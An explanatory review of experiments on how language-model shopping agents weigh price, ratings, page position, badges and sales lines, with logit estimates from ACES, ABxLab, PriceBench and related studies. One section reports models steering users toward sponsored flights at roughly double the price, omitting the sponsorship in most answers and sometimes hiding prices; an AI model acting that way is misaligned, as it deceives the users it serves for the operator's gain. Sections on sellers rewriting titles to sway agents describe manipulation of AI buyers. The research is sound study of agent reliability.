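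A model that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time, because seven of the eight listings are wrong. GPT-4o failed the rating test 71.7% of the time, as often as a buyer who spotted the better rating in 18% of trials and guessed in the rest. GPT-4o powered Operator, OpenAI's early agent for browsing and buying on the web.

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4, which almost never missed a 1% discount, failed the rating test four times as often as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. All seven models were much better at following explicit instructions. When the prompt specified a brand (Colgate toothpaste) or a budget (toilet paper under $10), only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever failed, and only on budgets. Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble only with colour instructions, missing the pink mousepad or stapler in 3.8% of trials.

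Many of the price errors would cost a user very little. Missing a 1% discount on a $10 pack of toilet paper wastes ten cents. In another test, each listing had its own random price, with a standard deviation of 30 cents. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest listing in 12.6% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8.3%, both higher failure rates than with a single 1% discount. But the cheapest of eight such prices is on average only 17 cents below the next one, which is trivial for a washing machine. When the researchers raised the standard deviation to 20% of the average price, the average gap grew to about 11% of that price. GPT-4.1's failure rate then fell to 0.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still failed in 4.3% of trials.

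Allouah and colleagues read the explanations that accompanied the wrong choices. In some, the model treated all eight products as identical, so it may not have registered the difference. In others, it named the best listing and then chose another without saying why. In the rest, it gave a reason, for example that the lower price was probably a display error or that the "standard" price was the safer choice. These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices. Suspicion of a low price can be reasonable, since an oddly cheap listing on a real marketplace may be a counterfeit, but that argument is weak for a 1% discount and doesn't apply to a rating that is 0.1 higher.

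### Weights on price, ratings, badges and position

The dominance tests show whether a model responds to a difference, but not how much it would pay for one. To measure that, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 pages per category and randomised almost everything on them. They shuffled the positions and multiplied each price by a random factor, which for about two-thirds of listings lay between 0.74 and 1.35. They moved ratings up or down, so that a product rated 4.5 could show anything from 4.1 to 4.9, and scaled the number of reviews. They also randomly assigned three badges: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a notice that only a few items remained. Because the changes were random, any effect they have on sales is not due to the quality of the product.

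They then fitted a logit choice model. The utility of product $j$ on page $i$ is

$$U_{ij}=\beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top}x_{ij}+\beta_{\text{tag}}^{\top}t_{ij}+\beta_{p}\ln p_{ij}+\beta_{r}\,r_{ij}+\beta_{n}\ln n_{ij}+\theta_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $x$ records the row and column, $t$ the badges, $p$ the price, $r$ the average rating and $n$ the number of reviews. The constant $\theta_j$ absorbs whatever else is attractive about the product, such as its brand and photograph, and $\varepsilon$ is Gumbel noise. Price enters as a logarithm, so what matters is the percentage change: a 10% rise has the same effect on toothpaste as on a washing machine.

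| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 (against column 4) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 (against column 4) | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 (against column 4) | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Few items remaining | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
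| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating (per point) | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

*Logit weights estimated by Allouah and colleagues from the August 2025 runs. The weights on columns 2 and 3 for GPT-4.1, and on the scarcity notice for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, are not significantly different from zero.*

All three models prefer cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. A small seller that raised its price by 10% would sell about 14% less to Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% less to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

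To turn a weight into a change in sales, suppose a product has a share $\pi$ of purchases and gains a feature with weight $b$. Its new share is

$$\pi'=\frac{\pi e^{b}}{1-\pi+\pi e^{b}} .$$

If a product that Claude Sonnet 4 buys 10% of the time received the Overall Pick badge, its share would rise to 24.3%. The badge's weight for this model is 1.060, and $e^{1.060}$ is 2.886, so the new share is (0.1 × 2.886) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.886). The same badge would raise a 10% share to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

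A weight can also be expressed as a price change. If a product gains a feature with weight $b$ and the seller multiplies its price by $\lambda$, the product stays equally attractive when $\beta_p\ln\lambda+b=0$, which gives $\lambda=e^{-b/\beta_p}$. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the top row, that is $e^{1.224/1.623}=e^{0.754}=2.13$. A product in the top row could cost slightly more than twice as much as an identical one below it and sell equally well.

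| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| "Sponsored" badge | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |

*Price change that would leave the product equally attractive, from Allouah and colleagues.*

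The largest of these figures depend more on the formula than on the data. Only about 1% of the random price changes were a doubling or more, so the estimate for the top row is mostly extrapolated from smaller changes. It also pools all eight categories, and a model may well accept a doubled price for toothpaste but not for a washing machine.

The Sponsored badge reduces a product's sales when its position is held fixed, but advertisers usually pay for a better position as well. With Claude Sonnet 4, an advertisement that moved a product from the bottom row to the top would raise its share of sales from 10% to about 25%, despite the badge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge would nearly cancel the gain from the better position, and the share would rise only to about 11%.

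Trusting the Overall Pick badge may be reasonable on a real site, where the shop presumably has some grounds for awarding it. The preferences for position look like quirks of each model rather than inferences about quality. If the models favoured early listings because shops tend to put relevant products first, all three should prefer the left-hand columns, but only GPT-4.1 does. If all eight products were identical, the weights imply that GPT-4.1 would take the one at the top left 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often take the second one in the top row (27%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third (20%). The best slot for a shop to sell therefore depends on which model is buying.

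### The value of position depends on the page

The logit weights conflict with the dominance tests. A buyer with Claude Sonnet 4's estimated weights would hardly react to a 1% discount. If one of eight otherwise identical listings were 1% cheaper, this buyer would pick it about 13% of the time. It would therefore fail about 87% of trials, whereas the real Claude Sonnet 4 failed 0.5%.

To Claude Sonnet 4, position was worth more than 100% of the price on a page of different products, but less than 1% on a page where the products differed only in price. Noise can't explain the difference, because a less noisy buyer with the same tastes would still accept double the price for a product in the top row. The weight on position relative to price must have changed.

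*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which models chose between two listings that differed only in price. Position was worth at most 3.2% of the price to the models that responded to prices, 14.0% to GPT-4o mini, and over 80% to two small models that barely responded to prices. Yet across all 14,976 trials, which also varied sellers' persuasive cues, the models chose the first listing 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the cue had little influence.

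Position therefore seems to matter most when a model can't easily compare the options. When the page shows eight copies of one stapler, the model only has to compare eight numbers. Most shopping involves different products, where the model has to weigh a better rating against a lower price and an unfamiliar brand, and a small influence such as position can decide the choice. So a model can pass every dominance test and still be swayed by page layout in an ordinary purchase, and an estimate of position's effect on one page can't be applied to another.

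### Updates, instructions and text-only listings

While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and withdrew the older version. The researchers reran the same pages with the new model, keeping the products, prices and ratings unchanged. The best-selling office lamp changed from one by Torchstar to one by Sunmory, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share. To sellers, the update would have looked like a sudden shift in demand.

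The update also took the model from a very slight preference for the bottom row to a clear preference for the top. In a simpler version of the logit model that left out prices and badges, the weight on the top row went from −0.071 to 0.586. Both the preview and the updated model avoided the first two columns.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same estimates as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash's weight on the top row rose from 0.344 to 0.659, which raises the value of that row from 17% to 40% of the price. The experiment can't show whether Google had altered the model.

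Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025, and their poster for the revision lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects still differed from model to model, and the models still penalized sponsored listings and strongly favored products the shop endorsed. These tendencies therefore persisted through at least one change of model generation, but the size of each effect has to be measured again for new models.

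The researchers tried to reduce the effect of position by telling the agent to ignore it. In a further version, they added one sentence saying that the user was price-sensitive.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |

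*Value of the top row as a percentage of the price, calculated from the September 2025 weights of Allouah and colleagues.*

Telling the models to ignore position mostly failed. Claude Sonnet 4 would still have accepted an 80% higher price for a product in the top row. Perhaps the models do not detect the effect of position on their choices and so cannot correct for it.

The sentence about price had a much larger effect, so a user worried about overpaying does much better to state that preference than to tell the model to avoid a bias. Allouah and colleagues stress that some position effect remains. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on the top row fell only by about half, from 1.250 to 0.602, but the weight on price more than tripled. As a result, a place in the top row offset a price increase of only about a tenth, where before it had offset a doubling. The Overall Pick badge lost nearly all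 its influence on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and most of it on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The sentence about price may make the models weigh price too heavily. Under the standard prompt in September, the three models would have accepted a price 32% to 64% higher for an extra 0.1 of a rating point. With the sentence about price, they would have accepted one only 2% to 5% higher. Someone who calls themselves price-sensitive may still be willing to pay 10% more for a noticeably better washing machine. Neither the agent nor the user has any way of knowing how much weight the other gives to price.

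Agents may soon read product data directly instead of looking at web pages. To test whether the screenshots caused the position effects, the researchers gave the models the same eight products as a text list, with fields for price, rating, reviews and badges. The effects remained. Moving a product from last place to first was worth about 118% of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 58% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred third place, which was worth about 31% more than last, though it did only a fifth as many trials as the others.

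Badges mattered even more when agents read a text list of products than when they saw a screenshot of the page. In the text version, the Overall Pick badge raised a product's share from 10% to 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Sponsored badge cut it from 10% to 1.8% with GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that a badge is only a small patch of colour on a screenshot, while the list has fields for every product showing whether it is sponsored and whether it is the shop's pick. A shop that switches from web pages to data feeds would then gain influence over agents through its endorsements.

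### Listings rewritten to suit the buyer

Sellers can tailor product titles to a model's preferences if those preferences can be measured. In each category, Allouah and colleagues randomly picked one product that had made some sales. They showed GPT-4.1, now acting for the seller, the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it for a better title. They told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then ran the same 200 shuffled pages with the old title and with the new one.

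The new title raised the product's market share by an average of 2.69 percentage points when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4, 5.64 when it was GPT-4.1 and 4.83 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard errors are about 1.3 points each, so the gain for Claude Sonnet 4 is only just distinguishable from zero. The new title made no significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer. In the other six, the gain ranged from 9.0 to 23.6 points. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 24 comparisons, but not six of that size.

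With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a desk pad by Aothia gained 21.8 points after its title was rewritten. The old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned only later that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new title was shorter, put those features near the front and called the pad large. It added almost no information, because the old title already listed the material, the features and the exact dimensions, so the gain came from the wording. The same new title gained the pad 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

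There is only poor evidence that models favour their own prose. GPT-4.1 responded more than the other models to titles that GPT-4.1 had written, but the difference between its average gain and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash is well within the margin of error. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reanalyses earlier experiments on models choosing between texts, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over that of other models. It also found that order can easily distort such comparisons, with the first text chosen between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the texts. The desk-pad experiment avoids this problem by using the same shuffled positions before and after the rewrite.

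Sellers can't all gain market share by rewriting their titles, because shares add up to 100%. Aothia's extra sales came from Amazon Basics, Mroco and SteelSeries. If those sellers rewrote their titles too, the gains might cancel out or go to whichever seller tested its titles most thoroughly against the current model. Allouah and colleagues tried only one rewrite by one seller at a time.

### One page and no particular user

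All the product information available to the agent was on a single page. Allouah and colleagues note in their slides that the agent doesn't open product pages, read reviews, scroll through further results or go back to compare two candidates. Position might matter less to the final choice if the agent could gather more information in these ways, but it might matter more if the agent opened only the listings near the top.

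The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning, or chose models without it, arguing that shoppers won't wait for slow answers. This probably made the position effects larger. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the final choice mainly at low effort. Some models neglected listings in the middle of the page, and more effort reduced this in all of them. A company that turns reasoning down to save time or money may therefore make its agent easier for a shop to steer.

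No people did the ACES task, so the experiment can't show whether position sways the models more or less than it would sway human shoppers. Published estimates of how human shoppers respond to prices are broadly similar to the estimates for the models, but they come from very different settings.

The prompt is the more serious limit because it doesn't specify a user's preferences. GPT-4.1 would accept a price 67% higher for 0.1 of a rating point. That would be absurd for someone buying a stapler on a tight budget, but perhaps sensible for someone who has just thrown away two bad ones. Without a specified user, ACES can show that a model chose badly only when no user could want that choice, as when the model passes over an identical but cheaper product. A model that changes its choice because a product moved up a row comes close to that, since hardly anyone cares where a product appears on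 the page. For the weights on price, ratings and reviews, the experiment describes the models' default behavior, and only the version with a price-sensitive user begins to test whether they can follow someone else's preferences.

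## Ratings, nudges and sponsored offers: ABxLab and later tests of influence

ACES had no human shoppers to compare the models with. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between pairs of products. The models responded far more strongly than the people to ratings, prices and sales messages. But much of that response is what a careful buyer would do, so its size alone doesn't show that the models choose badly.

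### Two product pages and one added sentence

ABxLab, the software behind the experiment, sits between the agent and a website. Whenever the agent opens a page, ABxLab fetches it, changes a price or adds a sentence, and passes on the altered version. This lets researchers experiment on an existing site without building a shop. Cherep and colleagues used OneStopMarket, a shopping site that earlier researchers had set up to test web agents.

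The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to add "the best product" to the cart. It reads the page as text, without images, and can click, scroll and switch tabs. Before each action, it writes its reasoning and some notes. The trial ends when it puts a product in the cart or has taken ten actions.

ABxLab used 50 pairs of products. The products in each pair came from the same category, their ratings were at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. ABxLab added one of ten sentences to the first product, the second, or neither, which makes 1,500 set-ups. Some sentences appealed to expert opinion ("Wirecutter's top pick", after the product-review site), popularity ("a best seller") or scarcity ("a limited edition"). Others mentioned a drawback, such as a no-returns policy, or offered free shipping or a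 second item free. The researchers call all ten sentences nudges, a term for changes in presentation that steer people without restricting their options.

Cherep and colleagues repeated the whole design on new pairs with equal ratings, then used ABxLab to make the prices in those pairs equal too and ran it a third time. They ran over 80,000 trials in total. The 30 people recruited online made 50 choices each, but saw only the original pairs, in which ratings and prices could both differ.

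### People and models on the same pairs

The researchers report each effect in percentage points, as how often a shopper picks the product with some feature minus how often it picks the other one. An effect of 0 means an even split, 80 means the shopper picks the product with the feature about 90% of the time, and 100 means it always does.

| Shopper | Higher rating | Lower price | Favoured by the added sentence | Seen first |
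|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | (5.0) | (9.4) | 9.9 | (4.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | (−9.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | (−2.0) |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | (−10.0) |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| o4-mini | 81.2 | (12.4) | 8.5 | (11.1) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | (1.4) | (5.2) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | (7.8) | (9.0) | (0.7) | −35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (0.5) | 88.8 |

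*Effects in percentage points on the original pairs, from Cherep and colleagues. Figures in brackets are not significantly different from zero.*

A better rating shifted people's choices by 5 points and those of 14 of the 17 models by 34 to 81 points. Effects above 90 points occurred only on the matched pairs, which people were not shown. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93.2 points. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured whichever product it was shown first, by 92.0 points when ratings were equal and by 92.7 points when both ratings and prices were equal.

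The human estimates are imprecise: the price effect of 9.4 points isn't statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be near zero or nearly twice as large. The estimates also average over 30 people with different tastes. If half of them always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, each person would be responding to price as strongly as possible, but the average effect would be zero. Much less cancels out in a model's 1,500 choices because they all come from one buyer. The comparison therefore shows that models are more predictable than a group of people, but not that they are more sensitive than each person in the group.

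Sellers, though, care about buyers as a group, and a sentence that changes what a widely used model chooses shifts all its users' purchases in the same direction.

### Ratings first, then price

Price had a moderate effect when ratings differed. When ratings were equal, price determined most models' choices, and when prices were also equal, the added sentence had more influence.

| Model | Price: ratings differ | Price: ratings equal | Sentence: original pairs | Sentence: ratings equal | Sentence: ratings and prices equal |
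|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | (20.4) | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |

*Effects in percentage points, from Cherep and colleagues. The figure in brackets is not significantly different from zero.*

Cherep and colleagues infer that the models follow a hierarchy of rules, comparing ratings first, then prices if ratings don't settle the choice, and then other cues. Economists call the strict version of this lexicographic, because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. A strictly lexicographic buyer is consistent, and a utility function can represent its choices from any finite list of products, but it would pay any price for a rating 0.1 higher.

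The models weren't that strict, because price still influenced most of them when ratings differed. A logit buyer with fixed weights would also show some of the same pattern, because price can't change a choice much when the rating nearly settles it. When ratings are equal, the same price weight has a larger effect. By a rough calculation, fixed weights that reproduce o3's effects on the original pairs (77.6 points for rating and 15.2 for price) predict a price effect of about 43 points when ratings are equal. The actual effect was 83.3 points. Some of the gap may come from the products, since the equal-rating pairs were new and may have had larger price differences.

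A further test gives better evidence that the agents follow a rule. The researchers chose pairs of products with small, medium and large price gaps. Being cheaper raised a product's chances of being chosen, but being much cheaper raised them only slightly more. An agent that weighed money against other things should care more about saving $50 than $5. As in ACES, suspicion of very low prices may explain part of this result.

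### Which responses are mistakes

The size of Llama 4 Maverick's price effect, 93.2 points, can't show whether its choices were good, because the products differed and, as in ACES, the agent had no particular user to satisfy. If the products had been identical, an effect of that size would be nearly perfect.

A higher rating is also a reason to buy, but how much weight it deserves is an open question. Cherep and colleagues cite earlier research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. In one of their examples, a pair of headphones has a 70% rating from only two reviews, so an agent that decides on that rating is relying on almost no evidence.

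Some of the ten sentences should matter more than others. Free shipping lowers the cost, and a no-returns policy raises the risk. Wirecutter's recommendation is evidence of quality if it is real, but an agent reading a seller's page can't tell whether it is. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller line. Although few people need two virtual-reality headsets, the offer of a free second item increased choices of them by 52 points, compared with 61 for cookies.

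Tab order is the only manipulation that changes neither the offer nor the facts, so it tests rationality whatever the user wants. On the original pairs, order had a significant effect on 4 of the 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano took the first product about 94% of the time, almost regardless of price and rating. When ratings and prices were equal, order affected many more models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini both favoured the second product by 50.5 points. These effects are less worrying, because the user loses little when order settles a near-tie.

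### When the user's tastes are known

In a further experiment with six models, Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." The models followed these descriptions closely. When told that the user distrusted experts, they were almost unaffected by expert recommendations, which occasionally made them less likely to buy the recommended product. When told that the user highly valued experts, they almost always bought the recommended product and largely ignored price and rating.

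This suits a user whose tastes are that simple, but most people who trust experts also care about money. When told one preference, the agents neglected the rest. The sentence about price sensitivity had a similar effect in ACES. If an agent knows that its user trusts experts, a seller can exploit this and win the sale by writing that experts recommend the product.

Travel assistants also overshoot. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), hints that a user might prefer expensive options can push a model's willingness to pay to extreme values. The result also depends on whether the developer supplies the information as a description of the user, examples of past choices, or both. Two assistants given the same facts about a customer could therefore spend different amounts.

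### What a sales line is worth in money

The percentage-point change in how often a product is chosen is a poor measure of a strong cue. If two products are otherwise equal, a trivial reason may decide the choice every time, and a much better reason can't have a larger effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* avoids this ceiling by setting the cue against a price difference in the same trial.

The experiment shows a model two listings with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. One of them carries an extra sentence. The researchers then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, and record how often the model still recommends it. Each product carries the sentence equally often and appears first equally often. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction $g$ more, the sentence's price-equivalent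 is

$$\mathrm{PE}=\inf\{\,g : S(g)\le \tfrac12\,\},$$

the smallest premium at which the sentence no longer wins more than half the time. In a simple utility model where the sentence adds $\delta$ to the product's utility and the premium subtracts $\lambda g$, this equals $\delta/\lambda$. It is the same kind of ratio as the one that turned the value of a hotel's rating into euros.

At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials, and those with a serial number printed on the housing in 99% of trials. But it switched away from the serial number at a 2.0% premium, and from the best-seller line only at 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. ABxLab's large effects on fully matched pairs could therefore come from cues that agents would pay very little for.

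| Model | Best seller, 10,000 customers | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Only a few left in stock" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
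| Nova Micro | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |

*Price-equivalents for headphones, from* A Cue's Hidden Price.

The last column is the clearest test of rationality, because both sentences state the same fact. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for the cheerful version, while the wording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Some other rewordings had no effect on GPT-4o either. It was indifferent between "4.8 out of 5" and "9.6 out of 10", and between 25% of shoppers and 1 in 4.

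It also distinguished relevant experts from irrelevant ones. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% of a coffee machine's price, but one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%. This distinction is sensible if the recommendation is genuine. Scarcity was worth at most 2% of the price to any of these models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with few left in only 19% of equal-price trials.

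A large price-equivalent can mean that the cue is powerful or that the model barely responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro barely responds to price: when offered two identical products without any cue, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time, even at a premium of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responds sharply to price, so its price-equivalent is small even though the cue affects its choices. It chose the product that experts recommended in 75% of equal-price trials but switched away from it at a premium of 1.6%.

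These percentages are rough. The best-seller line was worth 10.0% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another, and rewording the question to GPT-4o moved the estimates for strong cues by up to about 8 points. A seller can still exploit the cues. For each of five headphone pairs, the researchers tried nine sales lines on GPT-4o, kept the most effective one and tested it again. The chosen line was worth 22% of the price on average, compared with an average of 9% across all nine.

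### Sponsored flights at twice the price

So far the seller has tried to influence the agent, but the company that runs the agent can also have an interest in what the user buys. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Princeton University and the University of Washington tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, stated that the site had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai.

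In one experiment, each model chose between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated the experiment. In the original study, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases.

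The models' recommendations also varied with the user's apparent income. Wu and colleagues gave each user a job and life circumstances that suggested a high or low income. Only 8 models recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users more than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro never did, and Claude 4.5 Opus did in 27% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised the rate for richer users by an average of 17.5 percentage points but had no clear effect on the rate for poorer users.

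To separate the user's interests from the company's, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the site's commission and fitted a logit model:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s .$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight, $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, $w$ is the user's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The constant $\alpha$ measures a general tendency to recommend the sponsor, $\beta$ the weight on the user's extra cost, and $\gamma$ the weight on the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent, and they were mostly not maximising the company's income. Many favoured the sponsor in general, but less so when the user could not easily afford the sponsored flight. When the user had only enough money for the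 cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that this shows only that models follow instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a rich traveller may gladly pay more to fly Emirates. The point about instructions is right, and the experiment doesn't show that any company's public chatbot steers its users this way. But quality doesn't explain the results, because the researchers assigned sponsorship to airlines at random, so the sponsored airline was on average no better than the one that cost half as much.

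Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini-instruct to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o did so in 45%. These rates are easy to get wrong because another language model has to read and classify each answer. In an early attempt, the classifying model ran out of room to reply, and the measured average was 4.7%.

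They also found a simple defence, which is for the user to ask for a neutral comparison table first. This reduced the rate to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. Seeing the prices side by side may make the more expensive flight harder to justify. Answers that gave the table without recommending a flight would also lower the rate. That would be fine for a user who reads the table, but it wouldn't help one who has left the purchase to the agent.

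### Why the same label helps in one study and hurts in another

In ACES, a "Sponsored" badge made models slightly less likely to buy a product. The agent there was working for a shopper, and the badge, on someone else's page, showed that the seller had paid for attention, which is a mild reason for caution. In the flight study, the agent was working for the booking site and learned about the sponsors from its own instructions. A model may therefore promote sponsored products when it works for a seller and still be wary of them when it works for a shopper.

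A model that recommends the sponsored flight may still be choosing consistently, according to a stable utility function that gives weight to the operator as well as the user. Tests such as GARP can't detect this failure to act solely in the user's interest.

The user also has less information than the ACES agent, which could see the badge. Wu and colleagues had users ask to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so about 94% of the time. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of answers on average and hid the flight's price in 21%. None of these answers contained false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

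A single product can combine these roles. ChatGPT now helps people buy things, and Maier and colleagues note that OpenAI began testing advertisements in it in January 2026. In such a product, the operator's instructions can strongly affect what the model recommends. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though usually still more often than the instruction allowed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often, at rates that often exceeded 90%.

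## Booking hotels: what 28 models pay for quality in PriceBench

In the Lisbon booking, the agent's choice depended on how much it would pay for a better guest rating. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated that amount for 28 models from eight developers by having them all choose from the same New York hotels. The estimates range from $68 to $1,071 a night for one extra point on a ten-point review scale. The ranking of the models is fairly reliable, but the dollar amounts are much less so. The highest ones mainly show that a model hardly responds to price.

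### The same hotels in both orders

PriceBench uses 179 real hotels, with one to five stars and prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each hotel keeps its star rating, neighbourhood, chain and amenities throughout, but six other attributes change each time it appears. Its price varies within its listed range, its review score by up to 0.2 points and its number of reviews by up to 10%. It also gets a new room type, cancellation policy and breakfast offer. Kireyev made 1,800 tasks with two hotels and 1,800 with three, and ran each task a second time with the options swapped. The prompt asks for a one-night booking, describes no user and allows only a single letter in reply.

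In one task, the voco Times Square South has three stars, a review score of 8.0 and a price of $148. The Kimpton Theta has four stars, a score of 8.2 and a price of $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the voco, while Phi-4 Mini chose the Kimpton. Neither choice is wrong, because the task has no user whose preferences the models must satisfy.

The main estimates come from the two-hotel tasks. If hotel A comes first on the list, the logit choice model is

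$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=c+\beta_{\ln p}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}+\sum_k \gamma_k\,(x_{k,A}-x_{k,B}) ,$$

where $p$ is a hotel's price, each $x_k$ is another attribute, and $\beta_{\ln p}$ and $\gamma_k$ are the model's weights on them. Only differences between the two hotels enter the equation, so whatever they have in common drops out. The constant $c$ captures any fixed tendency to pick the first hotel.

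Swapping the order of the hotels separates $c$ from everything else. Suppose an agent picks the cheaper of two hotels 80% of the time when it is listed first and 60% when it is listed second. The log-odds of picking the first-listed hotel are 1.39 when the cheaper hotel is first and −0.41 when it is second. Half their sum, 0.49, is the position effect $c$. Half their difference, 0.90, is the cheaper hotel's advantage without the position effect. An agent that ignored position would therefore book the cheaper hotel 71% of the time.

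### Five models that book whatever comes first

Before estimating any preferences, Kireyev checked how often each model picked the first hotel it saw. Five models almost always did: Llama 3.2 1B 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 99.5%, Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%, and the 8B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 88.2% each. Kireyev calls these models position-locked and excludes them from the later estimates.

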